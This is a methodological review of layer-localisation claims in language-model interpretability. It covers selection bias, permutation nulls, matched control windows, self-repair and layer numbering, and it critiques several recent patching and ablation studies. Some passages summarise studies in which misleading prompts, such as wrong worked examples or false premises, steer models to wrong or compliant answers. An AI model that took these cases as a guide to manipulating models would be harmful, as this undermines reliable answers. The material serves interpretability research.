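Choosing the layer on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most, on scales that run from 0 to 1. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the network's output only because the choice used the test data. In one of these, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

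Most of the inflation came from a single data set. From the values in the paper's table, π averaged 0.075 on recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease, where the test set contains only four people, and 0.013 on the other two data sets. π also overstates pure luck somewhat, because it includes the loss from a poor choice of layer, which a small validation set can cause. Eleven intermediate peaks survived the stricter selection. The largest was 0.202 above the output, but the same network with random weights had a peak of 0.183, so training can't explain most of it.

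### The answer-hijack study

Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (which has also appeared as *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*), dealt with both the search over layers and the choice of band. Tai took maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct could solve and added text that led them to a wrong answer: worked examples with wrong answers, a misleading riddle or a user's confident false claim. The two models and three kinds of text gave six settings, with 19 to 30 problems each. While the model generated its first few tokens, Tai replaced the activation at one layer with the activation from a clean run, then counted how often the right answer returned. Tai tested every second layer and the last one.

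The test statistic was the spread, which is the recovery rate at the best layer minus the rate at the worst. Some spread will appear by chance in any sweep. To measure how much, Tai shuffled each problem's successes and failures across the layers, recalculated the spread, and repeated this 5,000 times. With 19 problems and 15 layers, the 95th percentile of these chance spreads was 32 percentage points. With 30 problems and 17 layers, it was 27 points.

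Tai had also tried five patch lengths, from 1 to 16 tokens, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For the best patch length, the correction raised p from 0.031 to 0.156 for Qwen with wrong examples and from 0.020 to 0.101 for Qwen with a false claim, so neither result stayed below the usual 0.05 threshold.

In each of the 5,000 random half-splits described earlier, Tai used one half to choose the band, which included every tested layer with a recovery rate of at least 30%. The held-out gap is the band's average lead over the other layers on the remaining half. The p-values in the table below are for the best patch length in each setting, and the other columns are for one-token patches.

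| Setting | Corrected p | Splits that produced a band | Held-out gap, in points | Splits whose halves agreed on the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, riddle | < 0.001 | 100% | +32.6 | 33.3% |
| Llama, wrong examples | < 0.001 | 100% | +45.1 | 0% |
| Llama, riddle | < 0.001 | 89.4% | +17.7 | 49.3% |
| Qwen, wrong examples | 0.156 | 92.3% | +5.5 | 51.7% |
| Qwen, false claim | 0.101 | 25.1% | −6.4 | 0% |
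| Llama, false claim | 0.485 | 0% | – | 7.9% |

Three settings passed both tests. For Qwen with wrong examples, the gap was positive on average, but its 95% interval ran from −9.2 to +20.0. The false claims produced no stable band in either model.

Bands were much more stable than exact layers. For Llama with wrong examples, the two halves never agreed on the best layer, although this setting had the largest gap. This is probably partly because the halves divide a fixed set of problems, so a layer that does unusually well on one half must do that much worse on the other, and nearly tied layers tend to swap places. But the peak also moved in other checks. For Qwen with the riddle, three random seeds put it at layers 18, 20 and 26, and a run with higher numerical precision moved it from layer 26 to 20.

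Other studies have also located a band of layers more reliably than a single peak layer. *StateSwap* (2026), which examines how models represent the options in multiple-choice questions, fixed its window on 50 calibration examples before testing. It later resampled a set of 1,000 examples 500 times. Most of the ten highest-scoring layers in Qwen-2.5-7B fell between layers 11 and 20 on both of its measures, but the measures ranked individual layers differently. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), the same patched layers had significant effects under all three ways of pairing donor and target prompts, but none of the pairings gave enough evidence to name a peak layer. If neighbouring layers have nearly equal effects, a small change in the data can reorder them.

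Tai's result is weaker evidence for localisation than the gaps suggest, because two of the three confirmed bands are very wide. On the full data, the band for Llama with wrong examples ran from layer 12 to layer 31, the end of the network, so the 45.1-point gap is mostly a difference between the first twelve layers and the rest. The band for Qwen with the riddle ran from layer 10 to layer 27 of 28, with a break. Neither band leaves room for a control window of equal width. The only narrow band, layers 12 to 14 in Llama with the riddle, had the smallest of the three gaps. Tai also cautions that the 5,000 splits are not independent replications, since they reuse the same few problems.

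Held-out data protect against noise in the prompts but not against general fragility, because a search on either half of the data will find the same fragile layers. The researcher therefore has to use S in the search itself, not the target loss alone.

### Repeating the search under the null

A 32-layer model contains 528 runs of consecutive layers, counting every width. A researcher who picks the best of them can't judge it fairly against ten fixed controls, because the band was selected through a large search and the controls were not. A Bonferroni correction would account for the search, but it leaves little chance of a significant result when windows are scarce. With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, and correcting for two widths raises it to 2/11.

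Statisticians who scan maps for clusters face the same problem. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* describes their solution, which is to calculate the same statistic for the real data and for many random data sets generated under the null hypothesis. The statistic is the strongest cluster anywhere on the map, so every random data set gets its own full search. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* does this for a sequence of measurements on predicted protein structures. It finds the largest deviation anywhere in the real sequence and in each random permutation, then ranks the real one among the others. Tai's test of the spread works the same way, because each shuffle has its own best and worst layer.

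For a contiguous band, Tai's shuffle would be too lenient because it breaks up neighbouring layers. In the film-review example, both tasks use the same texts, so each review has a difference between target and off-target loss at every layer. A researcher could instead shift each review's row of differences by a random number of layers, wrapping around at the end. This keeps neighbouring layers together except at the join, but removes any tendency for the effect to appear in the same layers across reviews. The researcher then searches the shifted data for the best band, records its lead over the other layers, and repeats the whole process 999 times.

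With 999 shifted data sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, even though the model has no more windows than before. The p-value can be this small because the test only checks whether the location is consistent across reviews in this one model. Wrapping is acceptable here because it only rearranges recorded results and doesn't require intervening on a window that joins the two ends. However, the rows contain single-layer effects, so a band found this way still needs to be tested with a joint intervention on held-out reviews.

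Whichever null a researcher uses, the search on the null data must be as wide as the search on the real data. A researcher who tried three widths, two recovery thresholds and five patch lengths before settling on a band has to run all thirty combinations on every null data set, including those left out of the published paper.

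## What have tests against other windows found?

Published comparisons usually find that some windows matter more than others. In most of these comparisons, however, the windows also differ in how close they are to the output, and this difference alone can favour one window.

### Random windows in 13 models

Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares its handoff layers with random windows of the same width. For each of 17 concepts in 13 models, Henry estimated the concept's direction in every random window, removed it there and measured how much this reduced the separation at the final layer. He then compared these reductions with the one at the handoff layer. He used 30 random windows per concept in six models and 50 in the other seven.

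The handoff layer did better in 169 of 221 cases (76.5%), and the median ratio between the two reductions was 1.68. In ten models it did better for most concepts. In the other three, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and gpt2, it did better for only six of 17 concepts each, with median ratios of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.00. The ratio for gpt2 is zero because of a known problem: removing a direction at its handoff layers often increases separation. Henry has no explanation for the two Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the handoff layers had done better than the layers where separation peaked for nine of 17 concepts, so a layer can do better than the peak layer and still do worse than an arbitrary one.

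The handoff layer can win this test even when some random windows do as well or better. In pythia-70m, it won for all 17 concepts, but the median p-value was 0.22, so in the median case about one random window in five did at least as well. The handoff layer must therefore have beaten a typical window (Δ_mean), not the best one (Δ_max). Only 41 of the 221 cases (18.6%) had a p-value below 0.05.

The 17 concepts in a model are also correlated, and Henry did not run a test across models. A sign test on the ten successes in 13 models gives a one-sided p-value of 0.046. Henry advises against counting the success in gemma-2-2b, where the estimated directions are unstable, and without that model the p-value is 0.073. Five of the successful models belong to the Pythia family, so the models are less independent than the sign test requires.

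Depth may explain most of the advantage. Late ablations have an advantage in Henry's measure, and a concept's main handoff layer lies on average 78% of the way through the network, while random windows can fall anywhere. In three models, he removed directions at every combination of a concept's handoff layers, and the deepest layer had the largest individual effect in 40 of 42 cases. If an ablation's effect grew only with depth, a layer 78% of the way through would beat about 78% of random windows, giving a p-value of about 0.22. The median p-values in the ten successful models ranged from 0.067 to 0.36.

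Henry's corrected depth-matched control supports this explanation. In the same 13 models, the handoff layers outperformed layers at nearly the same depth in only 105 of 221 cases (48%). In phi-2, they outperformed random windows for 16 concepts but depth-matched layers for only two. The depth-matched layers were often close neighbours of the handoff layers, so a broad region of late layers could still matter more than the rest of the network.

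### Fifty draws from six layers

Henry gives the smallest possible p-value as 1/31 (about 0.032) for 30 windows and 1/51 (about 0.020) for 50. These minimums are correct only if the windows all differ. Pythia-70m has six layers, so it has at most six windows of any one width, and at least 44 of its 50 draws must be repeats. Even if a window could be any set of layers, six layers form at most 20 sets of the same size.

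With six possible windows, the handoff layer can be compared with only five others, so p can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. The problem affects every model tested with 50 windows, because none has more than 36 layers. The minimums in the table assume windows of one layer. Henry doesn't state the width used in the test, but his main ablations acted on single layers, and wider windows would only raise the minimums.

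| Model | Layers | Smallest possible p | Concepts for which the handoff layer won | Concepts reported with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-70m | 6 | 0.167 | 17 of 17 | 0 |
| pythia-160m | 12 | 0.083 | 17 of 17 | 2 |
| pythia-1b | 16 | 0.063 | 14 of 17 | 1 |
| pythia-410m | 24 | 0.042 | 15 of 17 | 2 |
| opt-1.3b | 24 | 0.042 | 9 of 17 | 2 |
| phi-2 | 32 | 0.031 | 16 of 17 | 6 |
| gpt2-large | 36 | 0.028 | 13 of 17 | 4 |

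Pythia-160m and pythia-1b have three results below 0.05 in total, which a ranking among distinct windows could not produce. In pythia-70m, the repeats may instead have raised the p-values. If the draws could include the handoff layer itself, about eight in 50 would do so, and each would count as a tie. The median p-value of 0.22 corresponds to 11 draws in 50, so the handoff layer may often have been the best of the six.

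A smaller doubt concerns how Henry calculated the p-values. The stated minimums come from (k + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random windows and k is how many of them match or beat the handoff layer. But all the median p-values in the tables are multiples of 1/30 or 1/50, which fits k/m instead. If one of 30 random windows matches or beats the handoff layer, k/m gives 1/30, or 0.033, which is below 0.05. The correct formula gives 2/31, or 0.065.

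It is also unclear whether Henry removed the direction at one of a concept's handoff layers or at all of them. If he removed it at all of them and the random windows covered only one layer each, this test has the same mismatch in the number of sites as his first depth-matched control.

### A window that ends at the output

Oh and Attie (2026) report a much sharper contrast in *Squish and Release*. They gave OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model, 500 series of prompts, each series built on a false premise. By the last prompt in a series, the model usually wrote a professional document that accepted the premise. They recorded the last token's activations on a prompt the model firmly refuses, such as an order to commit war crimes, and patched them into the last prompt of each series. They called a series "released" if the answer then moved away from full compliance.

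| Layers patched | Series released, of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0 |
| 8–15 | 0 |
| 16–23 | 0 |
| 24–31 | 468 |

The four windows are equally wide, don't overlap and cover the whole network, which is rare in other studies. Oh and Attie report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸⁹, but it is for the difference across prompts. A test that ranks the four windows can't give a p-value below 1/4.

The successful window includes the last layer, and this could produce the result by itself. The model computes its scores for the next token as

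scores = U · norm(h),

where h is the last layer's output at the last token, norm rescales it and U is the matrix that turns it into scores. If the patch replaces h with the corresponding activation a from the donor prompt, the scores become U · norm(a), which are exactly the donor's scores. The answer will then begin with the first token of the donor's refusal, whatever the document was about, and an answer that begins as a refusal is likely to continue as one.

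The same thing should happen with any feature that shows in the first word of the answer. If the donor prompt led to an answer in French, patching layers 24 to 31 would make the new answer start in French, and a researcher could conclude that French is located in those layers. A patch in any of the three earlier windows is followed by at least eight layers that can still use the rest of the prompt and overwrite the patched values.

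One of Oh and Attie's controls fits both explanations. Activations from two prompts with false premises released 227 of the 500 series, while activations from matching prompts with true premises released none. Oh and Attie conclude that the patched activations encode the falseness of a premise. But the model is unlikely to object to a true premise, so copying its output state from such a prompt should leave the compliance unchanged anyway.

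The zero for layers 16 to 23 is more informative. The patch gave the last token the state of a prompt that the model refuses, and the remaining eight layers still restored compliance from the rest of the prompt. This suggests that those layers draw heavily on earlier tokens, but it doesn't show that they evaluate premises. To test that, a researcher could patch an unrelated feature into all four windows and see whether it also takes effect only in the last one. They could also try a window that ends before the output, such as layers 20 to 27.

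### Bands with only one edge

A patching sweep often shows where an effect begins but not where it ends. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patching at layers 24 to 33 had no detectable effect on the model's behaviour. At layer 36 the effect was 0.067–0.113, depending on how the researchers paired donor and target prompts. It was 0.30–0.40 at layer 39 and still 0.32–0.38 at layer 42.

Accuracy fell from above 0.9 to 0.53 over the same range of layers. General damage could cause this fall, but it would not carry the donor's information forward. When the researchers read the donor's value at layers 46 to 51, they found almost none after a patch at layer 33 (0.005), more after a patch at layer 36 (0.045), and a nearly constant amount after patches at layers 39 to 45 (0.087 to 0.089).

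These results support a lower boundary near layer 36, but they don't show an upper one, because the effect never declines after that. Later patches have fewer layers after them that could undo their effect. Two of the bands in Tai's answer-hijack study also continued to the last layer.

Even the lower boundary depends on the amount of data. With 60 examples, the effect at layer 36 was 0.067, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.167, so it was not significant. With 150 examples it was significant, although the estimate had hardly changed. If researchers define a band as the layers with significant effects, the band will tend to widen as they add examples.

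### Thirds of a network

*When Skills Fail to Compose* studies small blocks of learned input vectors, called skills, that each make a language model carry out one operation. Two skills that work well separately usually fail when combined in the same prompt. The paper tests an intervention to repair performance, first in all layers and then in each third of the network.

| Gain in percentage points | First third | Second third | Last third | Sum of the three | All layers together |
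|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter model | 39.4 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 46.8 | 44.2 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 43.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 48.5 | 89.3 |

Only the smaller model's response counts as localised under the study's rule, which requires one third of the layers to recover at least half of the full gain. In the larger model, half the gain was 44.65 points, and the first third recovered 43.7. Even with 500 test items, a score near 44% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the larger model's response could have been labelled "distributed" by chance.

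The sums support that label better than the threshold does. In the smaller model, the three separate gains add up to slightly more than the full gain. In the larger one, they fall about 41 points short, so almost half of the improvement appears only when the intervention covers more than one of the thirds. The first third clearly matters most when tested alone, but it does not produce the full gain. Intervening on the first and second thirds together would show whether the response needs a wider early band or contributions from the whole network.

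Three windows is a small number to compare, and the first may have an advantage because of its position. An improvement in the early layers can benefit all the later ones, while an improvement in the last third has few layers left to benefit. Patching, by contrast, can favour late windows.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* also tested whether a single location could explain the failures. In each of four models, the researchers used separate data to choose one layer and token position to patch, and the chosen layer was always 15. They then applied the patch in 39 cases where two skills had failed together. The patch raised the logit difference more than any control patch at the same position in 17 cases, but more than any control patch at any position or layer in only seven.

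A researcher who looked only at controls in the same position would therefore have found more than twice as many successes. This analysis was not planned in advance, and it used the logit difference without checking whether the model's written answers improved. The setting the researchers originally chose for each case matched the common one in only four of the 39 cases, which makes a shared location less likely.

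### A sham patch in every window

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) studies how vision-language models use spatial facts. It tests 32 windows, each consisting of one layer at one position in the prompt, and gives each window its own control. In each window, the researchers applied an informative patch and a sham patch, then subtracted the sham patch's effect on log-probability from the informative patch's.

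The subtraction can remove disruption that both patches cause, even if some layers are more easily disrupted than others. Unlike the specificity measure S, it doesn't require a second task. It may not remove the advantage of patching near the output, because an informative donor, unlike a sham donor, can pass on its answer there.

This stage used only 25 test sequences. The researchers kept the two windows with the largest positive differences, at layers 9 and 5, without requiring a minimum level of confidence. Picking the largest of 32 noisy effects overestimates their size, so the researchers treat the confidence intervals from this stage as descriptive. They fixed their choice before looking at results from the next stage.

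### Controls that keep the layers fixed

Some studies that claim a location use strong controls that are not other windows. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) examines eight sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. It compares each set with 20 random sets that have the same number of heads in every layer, and with another 20 that also match how strongly the heads attend to the image. In both comparisons, removing the selected heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets for seven of the eight sets. For two sets, the researchers increased the number of layer-matched random sets to 250, which lowered the smallest possible p-value from 1/21 to 1/251.

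Since every control uses the same layers, the comparison can't show that the layers matter. Adding a control of random heads from any layer helps separate the layers' contribution from the heads'. In Huang's test on GPT-2, choosing the right layers accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.412 nats lost, and choosing the right heads within those layers accounts for almost all the rest.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, trace how an outside suggestion, such as a wrong result from a calculator, gets into a model's answer. They place the point where the suggestion enters the answer at 79% of the network's depth in a Llama model and 81% in a Qwen model. One method they draw on, attention knockout, stops some tokens from attending to others. A common control for this method blocks the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the same layers. If this has much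 less effect than blocking the tokens that carry the suggestion, those tokens matter. To show that the layers matter too, a researcher would have to block those same tokens in an earlier or later window.

Another control keeps the same layers but replaces the intervention with a random perturbation of the same size, to estimate how much harm comes from disruption alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* suggests that this harm can vary greatly between models. The researchers placed a block of random vectors after a skill, matching the block's length and the size of each vector to those of a second skill. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first skill's effect survived in all 81 cases. In Gemma-3-1B, it survived in only 38 and disappeared in 16.

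When the real second skill replaced the random block, the first skill's effect disappeared in 73, 68 and 70 of the 81 cases, respectively. Disruption from length and size alone therefore explains little of the loss in the Qwen models, but it may explain a substantial part in Gemma. These perturbations changed the prompt, not a band of layers, but if the disruption they cause varies this much between models, a researcher should measure it separately in each model, and preferably in each window, instead of assuming one value.

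### Regions and missing off-target tests

Several of these results are stronger evidence for a region than for an exact layer. Henry split the passages for each concept in half, chose the handoff layers using one half and tested them on the other. The handoff layers beat the peak layers in 112 of 134 cases, compared with 113 when he chose and tested them on the same half. But the two halves gave the same handoff layer in only 55.2% of cases. Tai's answer-hijack bands were similarly more stable than their peaks. These results favour testing windows of several layers, although Henry's comparison still has its depth advantage.

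Neither Henry's random windows nor Oh and Attie's four-window sweep measures an off-target feature in each window, so their results can't distinguish a location specific to one feature from a depth at which the intervention works for any feature. Henry could test this fairly easily because his data cover 17 concepts in every model. He could remove the sentiment direction in each window, then measure how much separation is lost at the final layer for sentiment and for negation or urgency. The difference between the two losses would serve as S for that window.

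## What follows when the band does no better than its controls?

When a control window shows an effect as large as the band's, the localisation claim fails, but the feature may still be present in the band. The likely explanation depends on the pattern of results.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every window harms the target task about equally | General damage, or a feature that depends on the whole network | Whether the off-target task suffers as much |
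| No window does harm | No conclusion about location | Whether the intervention failed, other layers compensated or the windows missed the right layers |
| One control does as much harm as the band | The band has no priority over that control | Whether the two windows perform steps of one computation |
| The effect rises steadily towards the output | An advantage of acting late in the network | Whether unrelated features show the same rise |
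| The band harms every task | A bottleneck, or general fragility | Whether the band also carries the feature |

When ablating one control window does as much harm as ablating the band, the two windows are more likely to be successive steps in a computation than duplicate copies of the feature. If each window held a complete copy, ablating one would do little harm because the other would remain. In a computation with successive steps, layers 4 to 7 might work out a review's sentiment and layers 12 to 15 might turn it into an answer, so ablating either window would break the computation. Duplicate copies could explain a result in which no window does harm, but so could several other situations.

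### How later layers hide a loss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-documented example in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, help write that name to the output. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three heads reduces this margin only to 2.29, because eight other heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and these backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who ablated only the name movers could easily conclude that they hardly matter.

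This is an example of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Some of this repair requires no response from any later layer. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number N proportional to the stream's size (layer normalisation or a close variant). Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number N′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the head's direct contribution a disappears completely and nothing else responds, the logit ℓ changes by

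Δℓ = (N/N′ − 1)ℓ − (N/N′)a.

If a = 0.5, ℓ = 15 and N/N′ = 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. In this invented example, a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation accounts for "possibly 30%" of self-repair. Their calculation divides by the head's direct contribution, not by the total repair, and limits each share to between 0 and 100%. They treat the estimate as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

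Later work found a smaller role for normalisation in the cases it examined. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to normalisation. The 4.5% is not a direct correction of the earlier figure, because they swapped activations between prompts with opposite answers, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

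In the other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe, later neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If the head writes x and a later neuron responds with −0.7x, their net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the model loses only 0.3x.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair works this way. They studied four language models that judge whether a statement is true, and found one or two neurons in each that carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution of later units:

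E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for each unit, λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 a neutral one and λ = −1 the signal for the opposite verdict. A unit with a negative γ works against the main neurons. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the units' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well (an R² of 0.65 to 0.91). Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units were already opposing the main neurons in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases the opposition. Their evidence comes from one task, with the verdict read at a single token.

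A null result means different things in these two cases. If a spare copy takes over, the network stores the feature redundantly. If ablation weakens components that were opposing the band, there may be no second copy, and the small drop correctly measures the band's net effect but understates how much the band writes. Both can happen together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The response from backup heads grew, while suppression by another group of heads fell almost to zero. Suppression can't fall much further, so a wide enough ablation may exhaust this part of the repair.

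Comparing the band with its controls doesn't cancel out self-repair. In seven models, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mainly after ablating heads in later layers, whereas ablating early heads tended to make later components perform worse. Ablating a late band could therefore have a smaller effect than ablating an early control, even if both contributed equally. Matching the size of the intervention may not fix this. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found that compensation depended on what the ablated block computed, not on the size of the change.

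### Recomputing a feature after the band

Later layers can also compute the feature again from the input. *Gathered, Not Admitted*, an August 2026 study by Parsa Mazaheri, examines how a latent variable, which the prompt never states, reaches a form the model can report. In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B reads a passage and a table that assigns symbols to four languages, then answers with only the symbol for the passage's language, so it must identify the language without naming it.

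Mazaheri took the activations at the question from a donor prompt in another language and patched them into the target prompt, one layer per run. If the patch carried the donor's language, the model should look that language up in the target's table. With a Japanese target and a Swedish donor, for example, it should give the target's symbol for Swedish. The donor's own answer is usually different, so copying it would seldom produce this result.

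A patch that only destroys the computation would still sometimes produce the predicted symbol. To control for this, Mazaheri subtracted the average rate of the other two wrong symbols from the rate of the predicted one. If the model guesses evenly among four symbols, each has a rate of 25% and the difference is zero. Comparing with the unpatched run instead would show a gain of about 25 points from destruction alone, a mistake that had produced six false positives in an earlier run.

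A model with a broken computation doesn't guess perfectly evenly, so Mazaheri calculated the remaining bias. It was +0.4 points for one pairing of donors and targets and −1.5 for another, far below the effects of 30 to 40 points at layer 39. Layers 39 to 45 also passed a much stricter check that assumed the worst observed bias for every pair, but layer 36 did not. This control can't detect a patch that copies the donor's whole late computation, so Mazaheri also required the model to remain reasonably accurate on the original task.

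Patches before layer 36 had no detectable effect on the answer. Mazaheri favours the explanation that later layers attend back to the target's passage, which is still intact, and recompute its language. But later layers could also have overwritten the patched value, normalisation could have weakened it, or it could have been incompatible with the surrounding activations.

Mazaheri tried to test recomputation by also patching the last twelve tokens of the passage. On its own, this patch moved almost nothing to the answer position (0.0007 to 0.0025), and combining it with a patch at the question had no further effect. Mazaheri concedes that the intervention was too weak to test the explanation, because the passage reveals its language throughout, not just at the end. Mazaheri did not run a proper test, which would hide the passage from later layers after an early patch.

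Even when measured only three to five layers after patches at layers 24 to 33, neither of the study's two rank-based measures showed positive transport of the donor's language. Either the network lost the patched value within a few layers, or the patch never carried it in a form that later layers could use, so the null result at these layers is compatible with both recomputation and absence.

### Ablating more can do less

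If several sites carry a concept, we might expect ablating all of them to have a larger effect than ablating any one. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry ablated every combination of handoff layers, which allows this comparison in 42 cases.

| Model | Cases | Cases in which all sites together beat the best single site | Mean difference in the share of separation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 15 | 0 | −0.103 |
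| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 0 | −0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 13 | +0.061 |

The negative differences could arise because Henry estimated each direction in the intact model. Ablating an early site changes the activations that reach later sites, so the stored directions may no longer fit those activations.

Suppose that removing the stored direction at a late site normally eliminates the difference between the two groups of passages at that layer. Now suppose that an earlier ablation shrinks this difference by 20% and turns it, so that its cosine with the stored direction is only 0.5. Removing the stored direction then leaves

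0.8 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.69

of the original difference. Ablating both sites has removed less at this layer than ablating the late one alone.

Henry found some support for the first part of this account. In 37 of the 42 cases, ablating only the earlier sites reduced separation at the deepest one. But a smaller difference can still point in the same direction, and the reduction was largest on average in Qwen, where joint ablation helped most often. Henry says the data can't distinguish stale directions from a genuine interaction between the sites, and doesn't attribute the models' different results to their architecture.

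A researcher can avoid stale directions by ablating the first site, rerunning the model, estimating the direction at the next site from the altered activations, and repeating this for each later site. A band of eight layers needs the same procedure if the intervention removes a separate direction at each layer. Otherwise, a wide ablation could appear harmless because most of its directions no longer fit the altered activations.

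### Telling absence from redundancy

Before looking for redundancy, a researcher should check that the intervention removed the feature. A newly trained probe at the end of the band can show whether the feature is still readable, as it was after the failed ablation in gemma-2-2b. If the probe fails there but another succeeds a few layers later, the later layers have probably recomputed the feature, perhaps from other token positions.

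Zeroing can also fail by making a signal stronger. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for true statements and 11 for false ones, with a neutral value of 10. Setting the activation to zero moves it ten units below neutral, like a "true" signal at ten times its normal strength. This could help the model on true statements and hurt it on false ones, and the average effect might be close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues make this point about zero ablation generally, and recommend choosing the strength of an intervention instead of leaving it to the data. Reporting results for true and false statements separately would reveal the cancellation.

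Joint ablation tests directly for a second copy. The researcher ablates the band B and a control C separately and then together, and calculates

I = S(B and C) − S(B) − S(C),

where S is the specificity measure from the main test. If each ablation alone gives an S of 0.1 nats and the joint ablation gives 1.5, I is 1.3 nats, which suggests that each window can cover for the loss of the other. If the windows are successive steps of one computation, I will usually be negative, because the second ablation has little left to break.

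A positive I can also come from general damage that compounds, so the researcher should compare it with I for other pairs of windows. Gong and colleagues ran a similar check on the name movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Their method identified the backup heads with a score of about 0.94 when they removed the name movers and 0.40 when they removed the matched sets, where 0.5 is chance.

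The second copy may also lie outside the chosen control, so it is better to keep the band ablated and slide a second window across the remaining layers. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, however carefully a researcher measures each one. Only removing the component it backs up can reveal the difference. If no second window adds harm, it becomes more plausible that the feature is absent from the band, though a network with three copies would give the same result.

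Patching the feature in can reveal a copy that ablation misses. If either of two copies is enough, removing one from a prompt with the feature changes nothing, but adding one to a prompt without it may change the answer. If the model instead needs two parts together, removing one breaks the behaviour and adding one does little. A successful patch still needs control windows, and the researcher should measure the model's answer as well as any internal readout. Mazaheri found that patching the attention output at layer 39 moved an internal readout of the language nearly as far as patching the whole residual stream, but it produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 for the stream.

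Finally, a positive control shows whether the test could have succeeded. The researcher runs the same procedure, with the same number of prompts, on a feature whose location in that model is already known. In GPT-2 small, the name movers would be a useful choice. Removing all three lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, so an ablation test could miss heads already shown to be important. If it did, a null result for another band would be weak evidence that the feature isn't there.

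In most large models, researchers don't know any feature's location well enough to check the window test against it. They can instead plant a feature by training only layers 12 to 15 so that the model gives a particular answer to a made-up word, then run the test on that feature. Other layers would still help process the word, but the information linking it to the answer would have to come from the trained layers. A planted feature may be less redundant than one learned in ordinary training, so a test that finds the planted feature could still miss a natural one.

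The off-target task needs a positive control as well. In Mazaheri's study, one ablation at layer 39 hurt performance on tasks that required the passage's language but not on a control task, detecting whether the passage contained a question mark. To show that accuracy on the control task could fall, Mazaheri cited a harsher ablation at the same layer that lowered it by 22 points.

A positive control in one model can't validate the test in another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 61% of the language questions correctly before any patch, and Mazaheri found no interpretable effect at any layer. He attributes the lack of an interpretable effect to the low starting accuracy and doesn't count it as evidence against the result in Qwen.

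## How is a band of layers converted for a model of different depth?

Someone who repeats a matched-window test in a second model has to decide which of its layers correspond to the claimed band. The usual method is to keep the relative depth. If the band starts at layer s and is w layers wide in a model with L layers, then in a model with L′ layers

start = s · L′/L and width = w · L′/L,

both rounded to whole layers. Layers 12 to 15 of a 32-layer model (s = 12, w = 4) become a ten-layer band that starts at layer 30 of an 80-layer model, so layers 30 to 39. Converting the numbers 12 and 15 separately would give 30 and 37.5, which is one or two layers too narrow, because the original band extends to the end of layer 15.

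Even if relative depth is the right scale, the conversion works only when both studies number their layers the same way, and they often don't.

### What "layer 12" refers to

Some authors count layers from 0 and others from 1, so "layer 12" can be the thirteenth layer or the twelfth. Numbering can also differ within one software library. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used library of language models, describes the hidden states as one entry for the output of the embeddings (the token vectors that enter the first layer), if the model has an embedding layer, plus one for the output of each layer. A 32-layer model with an embedding layer therefore returns 33 hidden states, numbered 0 to 32, but only 32 entries for attention weights, so the same number refers to different layers in the two lists. PaddleNLP and EasyDeL, two other libraries, document their hidden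 states in the same way.

| Source of the number 12 | What it refers to, counting layers from 0 |
|---|---|
| A list of layers that starts at 0 | Layer 12 |
| A paper that counts layers from 1 | Layer 11 |
| Entry 12 of the hidden states | The output of layer 11, which is the input of layer 12 |
| Entry 12 of the attention weights | The attention inside layer 12 |

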